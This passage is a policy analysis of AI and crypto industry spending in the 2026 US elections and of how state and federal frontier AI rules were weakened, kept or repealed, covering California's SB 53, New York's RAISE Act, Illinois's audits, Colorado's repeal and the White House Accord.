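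Leading the Future concentrated on Texas's open congressional seats. Its Republican committee, American Mission, spent about $747,000 on Chris Gober and $511,000 on Jessica Steinmann, and both won their nominations. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising for Gober. It also spent almost $130,000 on Jace Yarbrough, who won his nomination when the runner-up withdrew before the runoff. Voters in these crowded primaries could not choose by party, so the money may well have mattered, but the group also picked candidates who already agreed with it and had a good chance of winning. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, described the strategy as electing "kindred spirits."

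Less is known about spending in other states. Jenkins lists Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Ohio and South Dakota among the main destinations for AI money in state races. Leading the Future endorsed 18 Republican legislative candidates across eight states and spent $800,000 on Ty Masterson, the president of the Kansas Senate, who won the Republican primary for governor. White's tracker uses federal filings, but spending on state candidates is reported in 50 separate disclosure systems. National win rates for AI money therefore leave out most of the races that decide who writes state AI laws.

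### The campaign against Alex Bores

The year's largest fight over a state AI law took place in a race for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Public First spent about $13 million for him by Jenkins's account and about $15 million by Stan's. Guardrails Alliance, which two Democratic operatives had founded that month, added $285,000. Bores lost even though AI-focused committees spent nearly $19 million supporting him, more than twice the AI money spent against him.

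The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future kept Bores, who had sponsored a state AI law, out of Congress without gaining an obvious ally there. If it meant to deter other legislators, the result was mixed. They saw that sponsoring an AI bill could bring $8 million in attacks, but also national attention and $19 million in help. Few state legislators could count on that much help, though, and attacking one would cost far less than $8 million.

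Sledge argues that this primary led the industry to keep a lower profile. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. By late October, only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. OpenAI's president was one of that network's main donors, but the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

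### The close races for Congress

Over the whole cycle, AI committees spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, and crypto committees spent $170.5 million on 100. Reports often combined the two industries' spending, which makes AI spending look larger and more partisan than it was. Crypto committees spent almost three times as much helping Republicans as helping Democrats. AI committees spent more helping Democrats ($50.2 million) than Republicans ($28.8 million), though nearly $19 million of the Democratic total went to supporting Bores.

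By the morning after the election, news organizations had called twelve of the competitive races in which these committees had spent money. White counted nine losses, two wins and one mixed result:

| Race | AI money | Crypto money | Result for the spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | – | $64 million | Lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million | – | Lost |
| Wisconsin 1st District | – | $1.9 million | Lost |
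| Michigan Senate | $1 million | $810,000 | Lost |
| Texas Senate | – | $1.4 million | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 | $200,000 | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 | $700,000 | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 | – | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 | – | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for the Republican, $612,000 against | – | Mixed |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 | $13.9 million | Won |
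| Colorado 8th District | $1.6 million | – | Won |

Three of the nine losses involved only crypto money, three only AI money and three both. The overwhelming majority of the $74.7 million spent on the losing side came from crypto, because about 86 percent of the total went to the Ohio race, in which Brown returned to the Senate.

The AI column also combines spending by groups on opposing sides. The Colorado win belonged to supporters of regulation, as did a good part of the North Carolina result, where Guardrails Alliance spent against a Republican whom Leading the Future had helped in her primary. The AI money in Alabama came from Public First and backed the losing side. Leading the Future's largest general election spending was on Darline Graham in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline." Stan puts the network's spending on her at $4.8 million, somewhat more than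 White does.

The crypto network Fairshake also lost in Michigan's 4th District, which was undecided at first. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that by November 13 the network had lost three of its four competitive general election races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, primaries included. A Fairshake spokesman reported winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent, but about half of the network's $154.5 million had backed losers.

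White's *Election results* shows that the spenders got the result they wanted in 80 of the 88 seats with crypto or AI money in the primary. But 28 percent of the primary money went to the losing side. The win rate was higher by seat than by dollars because the committees spent small amounts on many strong candidates and spent the most where the result was uncertain.

*Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that crypto's committees had raised roughly $260 million, so they may still have around $90 million. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left. Both can keep threatening legislators, but the threats are less intimidating after Ohio.

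### Whether money wins where voters look away

Technology's favored candidates mostly won in Assembly races, which get little news coverage and where a million dollars pays for a lot of campaigning. The industries lost in Senate races, which get much more coverage. This contrast between Sacramento and Washington is consistent with the idea that money works best in obscure races, but the two sets of races also differed in several other ways.

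Party is the most important factor. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and most of the losing candidates in the table were Republicans. In California, technology committees mainly backed Democrats, but California Leads also backed some Republicans for the same obscure offices on the same day. Senator Tony Strickland, Assemblymember Greg Wallis and the state Senate candidate Ed Musgrove all lost. If voters' inattention were enough for money to win, the money should have helped these three as well. Their defeats fit better with the experiments on advertising, which suggest that it has little influence when voters can rely on party labels, even in a general election for the state legislature.

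Analysts told KQED that technology-funded committees in California mostly succeeded by boosting Democrats in safe blue districts, where any Democrat would have won in November. That explains the November results but not the primaries, because a district's partisan lean doesn't decide which Democrat advances. The June primary was the real test for Pulido and for Ayanna Davis, whom Grow California supported in a Los Angeles district that had favored the Democratic presidential candidate by more than 43 points in 2024. A fair count of what the money achieved would include only contests between candidates of the same party and would account for who was ahead before the spending began. Public polling of such races is rare, so nobody can do that count properly.

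At least one win came in a competitive district. Andrae Gonzales, a Bakersfield council member, had $1.66 million in support from California Leads and won an Assembly district that had split almost evenly in the 2024 presidential election. Filings that CalMatters (2026) collected before the primary also show that a union committee spent $197,000 against him. But Democrats gained eight Assembly seats in 2026, including several that had leaned Republican, so Gonzales may not have needed the help.

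Rival spending explains only some of the results. Elward and Lopez won with substantial money behind them, and Briceño lost with little. In Illinois, Fairshake spent $10 million against Lieutenant Governor Juliana Stratton in a Senate primary, but a committee supported by the governor raised about $12 million for her, and she won by nearly 8 points. Bores, however, lost even though more money was spent for him than against him. His race drew so much attention that more ads on either side may have made little difference.

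The spenders' aims are harder to establish than whether they won. Larsen, Grow California's principal funder, also funds You Can Push Back, a super PAC concerned mainly with AI regulation, which spent $977,000 in Colorado helping a Democrat whose victory White credits to pro-safety AI money. It would therefore be a mistake to count Grow California's $24 million as spending against AI rules. Larsen and Ripple also gave $10 million to a committee opposing a proposed one-time tax on California billionaires, and technology donors have openly said they want to reduce unions' power in Sacramento.

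AI policy could still change as a side effect. Briceño and Lopez both called for regulating AI, and a legislature with fewer labor Democrats may pass fewer limits on automated management or replacing workers. Frontier AI laws depend less on unions. Advocacy groups concerned with AI sponsored SB 53, and a moderate Democrat elected with help from landlords and Airbnb might not object to catastrophic risk reporting.

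### Advertisements that leave out AI

By August the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, had collected more than 175 ads from AI super PACs. Most did not discuss AI, so voters could hardly have ignored a debate about it in the ads. American Mission presented Gober as a "MAGA warrior." California Leads promoted Gonzales with testimonials from working-class supporters, including a union electrician, while ads for Pulido emphasized his ties to the community.

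The committees had a good reason for this. Voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on election day, according to Stan, so advertising AI companies' support would have been a liability for a candidate.

Opponents tried to tell voters about the technology industry's spending. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races for Congress and governor in which campaigns ran ads about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024. One ad attacked Laurie Buckhout, the North Carolina Republican, for her support from an AI super PAC. The number of campaigns using the message doesn't show that it works, although the group concludes that it does. Campaigns copy one another, and Democrats were likely to do well in 2026 anyway. Wolffe found that critics publicized technology spending in California's legislative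 races without producing a general backlash. Elward's win suggests that the message can help a candidate who has the money and volunteers to deliver it.

A seat won this way gives an AI company an uncertain return. Pulido's voters gave him no mandate on AI, so he is free to support or oppose the industry. The incentive to cooperate comes from the next election. Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Texas Tribune that policymakers may be afraid to anger an industry that has spent heavily once and will presumably do so again. California Leads' strategist has promised that the group will keep up its efforts in 2028.

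For now, few seats are involved. Democrats hold 68 of the Assembly's 80 seats, and an ordinary bill needs 41 votes. Even if all nine of the new business-backed Democrats sat in the Assembly, an AI bill could lose their votes and those of 18 other Democrats and still pass without Republican support. A few members have much more influence on the committee that hears the bill.

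## How frontier AI bills changed on the way to becoming law

The first frontier AI laws took shape between 2024 and mid-2026, before the newcomers elected in 2026 took office, largely through late amendments and bargaining with governors. The main bills in California, New York and Illinois all passed their legislatures. Industry groups that could not stop them there often got much of what they wanted later, though it is hard to say how much of this was due to lobbying.

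The table compares the main versions in California and New York. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with the wording that legislators had passed in June, so one column covers both dates.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE, passed and signed 2025 | RAISE, amended 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models costing over $100 million to train or $10 million to fine-tune | Models above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Same as SB 53 |
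| Before release | Safety protocol, ability to shut the model down; no release at unreasonable risk | Published framework and transparency report | Safety protocol, safeguards, test records others can replicate; no release at unreasonable risk | Same as SB 53 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; theft of weights counts only after death or injury | 72 hours; theft of weights counts if it shows increased risk | 72 hours, with SB 53's definition |
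| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None | None |
| What the state can sue over | Any breach, including an unsafe release | Missing or false documents, unreported incidents, broken commitments | Any breach, including an unsafe release | Same as SB 53 |
| Largest fines | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

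SB 1047's largest fines for a model that cost $100 million to train would have been $10 million and $30 million, the same as the caps New York's legislators chose a year later. The amendments cut New York's caps by 90 percent, to $1 million and $3 million.

### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 and softened it before it reached the governor. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, a change made before one committee vote gave oversight to a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

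Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it selected models by size. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security," since smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by computing power and narrows the group further with a revenue test. This suggests that size was not his decisive reason for vetoing SB 1047.

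Newsom also asked for rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, and this objection shaped the next bill, SB 53. He appointed a group of experts, and the bill's supporters based their case on the group's June 2025 report. But the report doesn't explain everything that was dropped between the two bills. It called for transparency about outside evaluations as well as companies' own tests, so it gave no obvious reason to remove the requirement for auditors.

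SB 53 left out the ban on unsafe releases, the shutdown requirement, the new board and the audits. Industry wanted these provisions gone, but a governor who thought they would hurt the state's economy might have wanted the same. In his veto message, Newsom mentioned that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against curtailing innovation. CalChamber, thanking him for the veto, said the bill would have put the state's position as an AI hub at tremendous risk. The two arguments are so similar that we can't tell from the veto message whether lobbying changed his mind or he already agreed.

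The threat of federal action is the only possible cause of the veto that probably played no part. Newsom wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing, and he cited federal guidance then being prepared as an example of the evidence-based work he wanted. Senator Wiener objected that the veto left AI companies with no binding restrictions and that voluntary commitments rarely work out well for the public.

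### What SB 53 lost and gained

SB 53 at first covered only whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, according to the official summaries of each version collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The Senate passed it in that form 37–0 in May 2025. After the bill moved to the Assembly, Wiener added safety protocols, incident reports and fines, and then a yearly audit that would begin in 2030.

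The audit did not survive the summer. Another set of amendments, on September 5, rewrote much of what remained:

- A developer no longer had to describe its testing procedures "in specific detail," only how it approached them.
- Incident reports would go to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the attorney general.
- The attorney general lost the power to update the definition of the models covered.
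- Whistleblower protection narrowed to certain employees and, for safety concerns, to a "specific and substantial" danger.

The bill also became stricter in places. The September version was the first to require companies to send the state summaries of risks from internal use of their models. By the time the bill passed, the threshold for a catastrophe had fallen from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

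LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29–8. The Senate had voted 37–0 for the bill in May, but that version contained no safety duties for developers, so the drop does not necessarily mean the bill lost support.

The California Senate Rules Committee's official analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists about 50 supporters, including the state's labor federation, the California Democratic Party and the University of California. The eight listed opponents include the Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet. A few small AI companies are listed as supporters, but no large developer is listed under its own name on either side. The list is a poor guide to what each company wanted, because companies may prefer to let a trade group oppose a popular bill for them. Anthropic was the only major AI company to endorse SB 53 publicly, according to the San Francisco Public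 Press, a nonprofit news outlet.

The Public Press attributes the late cuts to lobbyists, who had told Wiener they disliked the early drafts. The order of events fits this account. The outlet asked for records of Wiener's contacts with companies, but he did not respond, and legislative officials declined to release them, citing an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence. Nobody outside those conversations can say who asked for which change.

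Wiener also had his own reason to compromise, since he needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his last bill. Industry pressure is nearly impossible to separate from the governor's preferences because each strengthens the other. For example, a lobbyist's warning that the governor will veto a bill is much more persuasive after he has already vetoed one.

Cost might explain the amendment that sent incident reports to the emergency office, which took some work away from the California Department of Justice. The department had expected to need about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff, and said it could not do the work without new funding. The state's budget is a weak reason for dropping the audits, because developers would have paid for their own. A more plausible reason is that no agreed standard existed for auditing the safety of frontier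 models, though the 2030 start date would have left more than four years to write one.

### What the $39 million covers

AI and cryptocurrency companies spent more than $39 million to influence California politics in 2025, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics*. The total combines campaign money, lobbying and "behested payments," which are donations to nonprofits made at an elected official's request.

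Most of this money was for the next election. Meta moved $20 million into a new committee of its own, and Meta and Google each gave $5 million to California Leads. Those three transfers make up more than three-quarters of the $39 million. At the end of the year, three months after Newsom signed SB 53, California Leads still had more than $9.5 million.

Lobbying was a smaller part of the total:

| Company | Lobbying in California, 2025 |
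|---|---|
| Meta | At least $4.6 million |
| Google | More than $3.5 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $300,000 |
| Anthropic | More than $200,000 |
| Coinbase | $200,000 |
| OpenAI | More than $155,000 |

As in the privacy fights, these sums aren't limited to one bill, and the session had more than 50 on AI. They also don't measure opposition, since Anthropic lobbied on the bill and then endorsed it. Google spent more the year before, when it put $10 million into fighting AI regulation and a bill to fund journalism. That spending can't be attributed to SB 1047 alone, and Google may have cared more about the journalism bill, which would have cost it money directly.

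Oil and gas companies spent about as much as technology companies in 2025, but nearly $34 million of their $39 million went to lobbying. By comparison, technology companies still spent fairly little on lobbying in Sacramento and an unusually large amount on future elections.

Unspent money can still affect a bill, as Chamon and Kaplan's theory of threats implies. Meta set up its $20 million committee in July 2025, about two months before the last amendments to SB 53. Catherine Bracy, whose group TechEquity favors AI regulation, told CalMatters that such a fund has a "chilling effect" on legislators who fear that a company might use it against them. She has good access to legislators, but her advocacy also gives her a reason to make this claim. SB 53 still passed, so any effect of this fear was on the bill's contents.

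Companies can make behested payments at the request of officials who aren't running for office. Meta made 34 of them, worth $1,245,000, at the request of Newsom and legislators from both parties. Newsom's spokesman said these donations do not influence the governor's decisions.

### How New York's bill became California's

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than California's SB 53. The June 2025 text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also required them to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours if the theft provided evidence of increased risk, even if nobody had yet been harmed. The amended law does not require a report of such a theft when nobody has been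 harmed. The San Francisco Public Press found that this change took only 12 lines copied from California's law.

The June text of New York's RAISE Act did not require audits, though some later accounts suggest that the rewrite removed such a requirement. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that the state initially passed one and then quietly removed it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, so legislators dropped them before the governor was involved.

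According to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025), the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, circulated a memo in June 2025 arguing that the RAISE Act and similar bills threatened New York's position as an innovation center. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reports that the network and the trade group NetChoice lobbied Hochul after failing to persuade the legislature. Alphabet and Meta also concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

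The American Innovators Network spent more than $100,000 on digital ads in the weeks before Hochul's decision, according to the San Francisco Public Press. That was far less than the millions Meta and Google spent on lobbying in California that year. Supporters outnumbered opponents 73 to 6 in letters to legislators, and polls showed 84 percent of New Yorkers in favor.

The venture capital firms behind the campaign against New York's RAISE Act wanted Governor Hochul to veto it. In December, she instead sent legislators a draft that replaced the whole bill with text taken almost word for word from California's SB 53. In Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, someone who had seen the draft complained that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would now become the ceiling. After ten days of negotiation, the sponsors accepted most of her draft, and Hochul signed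 the original bill on the understanding that they would pass the changes.

The sponsors still had some leverage, because the original, stricter law would have taken effect if the legislature had not passed the amendments by March 19, 2026. But legislators who broke such an agreement would have found it hard to get the governor to sign their next bill. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, so the original version seems to have been law for about a week.

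The bill's sponsors attribute the rewrite to industry pressure. Senator Andrew Gounardes said they "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the negotiations, and Fox News reported that Alex Bores blamed large technology companies. The American Prospect noted that the investor Ron Conway and the trade association Tech:NYC, both opponents of the June text, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. A Tech:NYC representative had said publicly that the group wanted the bill to look more like California's, which is what Hochul proposed.

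Hochul also took money from the other side. Bores co-hosted an October fundraiser for her campaign that raised nearly $250,000, and the guests included AI experts and software engineers. It is therefore not obvious which side would have won if donations alone had decided the matter.

Her stated reasons were that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and that matching California would create a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states. The first reason has some merit. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. That objection supports defining "unreasonable" or removing the release ban, but not cutting fines by 90 percent or ignoring stolen weights until someone is hurt.

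The wish for a single standard explains more, because California's text came with lower fines and narrower definitions. But it doesn't explain why Hochul's version kept the 72-hour deadline and gained an oversight office with power to write rules, which California lacks. The Public Press calls the two laws nearly indistinguishable in effect, which is fair for what developers must publish but overlooks that New York's office could add reporting duties without another vote.

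Federal pressure is the hardest cause to assess. Hochul sent her draft in the same week that President Trump signed his order against state AI rules, and his administration had been preparing it for some time. A New York law that matched California's may have looked easier to defend. But the order was directed at state regulation in general, and California's law was as likely a target as any.

The episode suggests why opponents fare better with governors than with legislatures. A campaign against a widely supported bill has to persuade dozens of legislators, who can share the blame. A governor decides alone, and Hochul was running for re-election. New York's procedure also let her rewrite the bill in private after legislators had voted on it publicly.

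### Illinois keeps its audits

Illinois soon went further than California with SB 315, which built on the California and New York laws and added yearly audits. Governing (2026) reports that the bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5. Governor JB Pritzker signed it seven months after Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

The main difference in Illinois was that the industry had split. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. California's bill had lost a similar audit requirement before the final vote, but Illinois legislators kept theirs, perhaps because TechNet could no longer claim to speak for the companies the law would cover.

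OpenAI's support is a little surprising, since its president was a main donor to a super PAC that wanted federal law to override the states. The company still preferred a federal rule, but its representative told a Senate committee in April that California, New York and Illinois could together set "a de facto national direction of travel." A company that already has to comply with two similar laws loses little from a third like them, and might reasonably prefer it to one with different requirements. It is unclear whether OpenAI supported the bill because of the audits or in spite of them.

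The audits are also less demanding than they sound. Levi and colleagues explain that an auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could follow its framework exactly and still release something risky. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report, so outsiders will at least learn where the company fell short of its own commitments.

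Illinois legislators passed the bill despite federal opposition, about six months after Trump's order, and Pritzker criticized Congress and the president at the signing. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20 percent of the country's population but 40 percent of its AI market. If that is roughly right, leaving those states to avoid their laws would be very expensive for a developer.

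In September 2026, California returned to outside assessment with SB 813 and AB 1405, which, according to CIO Dive, set out how independent organizations can assess AI systems and create a state registry of AI auditors. SB 813 had narrowed before it became law. The January version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), but the enacted law's title does not mention one. Connecticut passed an act in 2026 that, among other things, requires employers to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs.

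Jenkins reports that Florida's AI bill of rights, which Governor Ron DeSantis had championed, did not pass. It was more a consumer protection bill than a frontier law. Its failure shows that a governor's support does not guarantee passage, even when his party controls the legislature. The failure is weak evidence of industry influence, because Republican legislators also had a Republican president asking states not to regulate AI.

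### Colorado repeals a law before it starts

Colorado shows how an enacted AI law can fail. Its 2024 act covered companies that develop or use AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing. The act required these companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their systems. It also required companies using the systems to run risk management programs and assess the systems' effects every year. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 while expressing "reservations," according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

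The law was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025, then postponed the start to June 30, 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the law, and the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side. On May 14, Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the act before any company had to comply with it.

Colorado's replacement law, SB 189, dropped the duty of care, the risk management programs and the yearly assessments, according to *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). Companies must now tell people when software materially influences a consequential decision about them, explain an unfavorable result and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. But the new law also covers simpler software that the old definition of AI left out.

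Most of the Colorado law's troubles began before the federal government singled it out in Trump's order and then supported the lawsuit. Polis had doubts from the day he signed it, and the failed amendments and the delay both preceded the order. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that even the sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, came to regard it as "pretty aggressive." Federal pressure may have made changing the law more urgent in 2026. It is impossible to say whether Colorado would have kept more of the law without that pressure, because the lawsuit, the order and the approaching start date all added pressure to scale it back within a few months.

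Business opposition was also unusually broad. The act applied to ordinary employers, banks and hospitals as well as technology companies, and industry warned that some firms would avoid Colorado because of the cost, as Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* notes. The replacement contains special provisions for health care providers, insurers and lenders, which suggests that negotiators had to satisfy these groups. Illinois's biometric law drew similarly broad opposition once companies outside the technology industry had to pay damages. Frontier AI laws apply to far fewer companies, so a coalition of this size is less likely to form against them.

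Colorado's delay is the more worrying parallel for frontier laws. Opponents had more than 20 months between the law's signing and its first start date, including a full legislative session, and the postponement gave them another session. In contrast, SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it. Illinois's audits don't begin until almost 18 months after Pritzker's signature, so TechNet and others have the whole 2027 session to argue for weakening or removing them. A requirement is easier to repeal before anyone has complied with it, because companies have not yet paid to comply and no auditors depend on the work.

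### Early enforcement

Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that Colorado's new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but that the state has suspended enforcement because of xAI's lawsuit. Business groups have meanwhile turned to the attorney general's draft rules. The attorney general's office offered to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) replied in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise was not binding, and asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules are published. After an earlier round of comments, the office had already made several changes that the Chamber wanted.

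New York can expect the same kind of lobbying because its oversight office has general power to write rules. The office can tighten the RAISE Act without new legislation, but rulemaking also gives companies another chance to weaken the law, and few voters follow the process.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but outsiders can see little of how the state enforces it. The law exempts incident reports and companies' internal risk summaries from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymized summary of incidents until January 2027. A year without a well-known penalty could mean that companies complied, that no incident met the law's narrow definition, or that the state made little effort to find violations.

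Funding will affect which of these is true in later years. New York and Illinois can charge large developers for the cost of oversight, while California pays for it from the state's general budget. California's estimate of $2 million a year assumed that the justice department would receive the incident reports, so the cost may now be lower. The California legislature could weaken SB 53 by cutting this funding without changing the law's text.

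## How federal AI rules have fared

Congress has never passed a statute on frontier AI, so a later Congress has no such law to defund. Presidents have instead used executive orders, export controls and voluntary agreements with companies. Since 2025, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have also tried to stop states from regulating AI.

### The 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, and *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the legal database AGORA, classifies it as applying mainly to the government. The main exception was a reporting duty that Biden imposed under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from companies for national defense. Any company that trained, or planned to train, a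 model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its protection of the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

The order required less of companies than the state laws do now. Developers reported privately to the government and did not have to publish or follow a safety framework. In July 2024, agencies reported that they had finished every task due within 270 days on schedule (White House, 2024). The Commerce Department had begun requiring reports from developers early that year, and in September it proposed a rule to make them quarterly. It had not finished the rule when Donald Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, and revoked the order the same day.

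The order did fairly well on three of the four tests. It took one signature to adopt, it kept its substance, and agencies carried it out. It failed the fourth test, staying in force, because it lasted less than 15 months.

Some of the order's effects outlasted it. California and New York use the same 10^26 threshold in their frontier laws. The government's AI Safety Institute, created just after the order, survived under a new name and with a narrower mission. A 2024 memorandum on AI and national security also appears to have survived. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* doesn't mark it as defunct, though that is weak evidence that agencies still follow it.

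The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal research, became law on January 1, 2021, as part of a defense bill that Congress passed over Trump's veto. It is still in the US Code, according to the notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. But the act imposes no duties on AI developers, so nobody has had much reason to attack it.

### Why statutes outlast orders

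A president can end an executive order by signing another one. Undoing an agency rule takes longer, because the agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and give reasons that will hold up in court. Congress can also cancel a recent rule by a simple majority in each chamber if the president agrees. Repealing a statute takes a new statute, which usually needs the president's signature and 60 votes in the Senate to end debate.

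If the Commerce Department had finished its reporting rule in 2024, revoking the order alone would not have ended the reporting requirement. The rule still might not have lasted long, because officials could have stopped asking for the reports, and the Republican Congress elected that November could have canceled a rule issued so late in Biden's term.

Statutes aren't permanent either. *After Enactment* (2010), by the political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, followed federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. Programs were more likely to end when the party balance in Congress had shifted since their creation. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), by Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, studied when Congress amended major laws passed since the 1950s. The timing depended on political conditions both at passage and afterward,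 and laws passed under divided government tended to be amended sooner.

Any federal AI law passed in 2027 or 2028 would come from a divided government, with a Democratic Congress and a Republican president. Maltzman and Shipan's result suggests that Congress would amend it fairly soon. But amendments can strengthen a law as easily as weaken it, and Connecticut and Oregon have both used them to strengthen their privacy laws.

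Neither study compares federal statutes with state ones, so they can't show which last longer. Their findings may also be too optimistic for frontier AI. Unlike a disclosure law, many of the programs that Berry and his colleagues followed paid people or organizations, who then had a reason to defend the programs.

### Federal power over AI companies in 2026

In June 2026, Trump signed an order that revived part of what he had revoked, setting up a process for the government to examine powerful models before release. According to PPC Land, a May draft gave the government 90 days for each review, but the signed version allows 30. A consultant quoted there attributes the delay in signing to objections from industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised Trump on AI. Federal rules can therefore be weakened in private, much as SB 53 was, and doing so requires persuading fewer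 people. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final order, according to Fortune (2026).

In August the administration went over its evaluation framework with the companies but declined to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules," according to a later Fortune (2026) article.

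That article also describes the most forceful action any American government has taken against a frontier developer. In June, federal officials, without a new AI statute, put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market. The government then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available again. California and New York cannot do this under their frontier laws, because neither law lets officials hold back a model.

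However, this power depends almost entirely on what the president wants. Export controls are based on statutes, but officials decide whether to apply them to a particular model, and the next administration could decide differently without changing any law. Companies also can't easily predict when officials will step in, so a published rule, even a stricter one, would be more useful to a company planning a release.

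### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of protection:

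- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use
- an internal team that checks those controls and makes sure problems get fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives reports from all of these people

The Accord initially set no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and to aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by then. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

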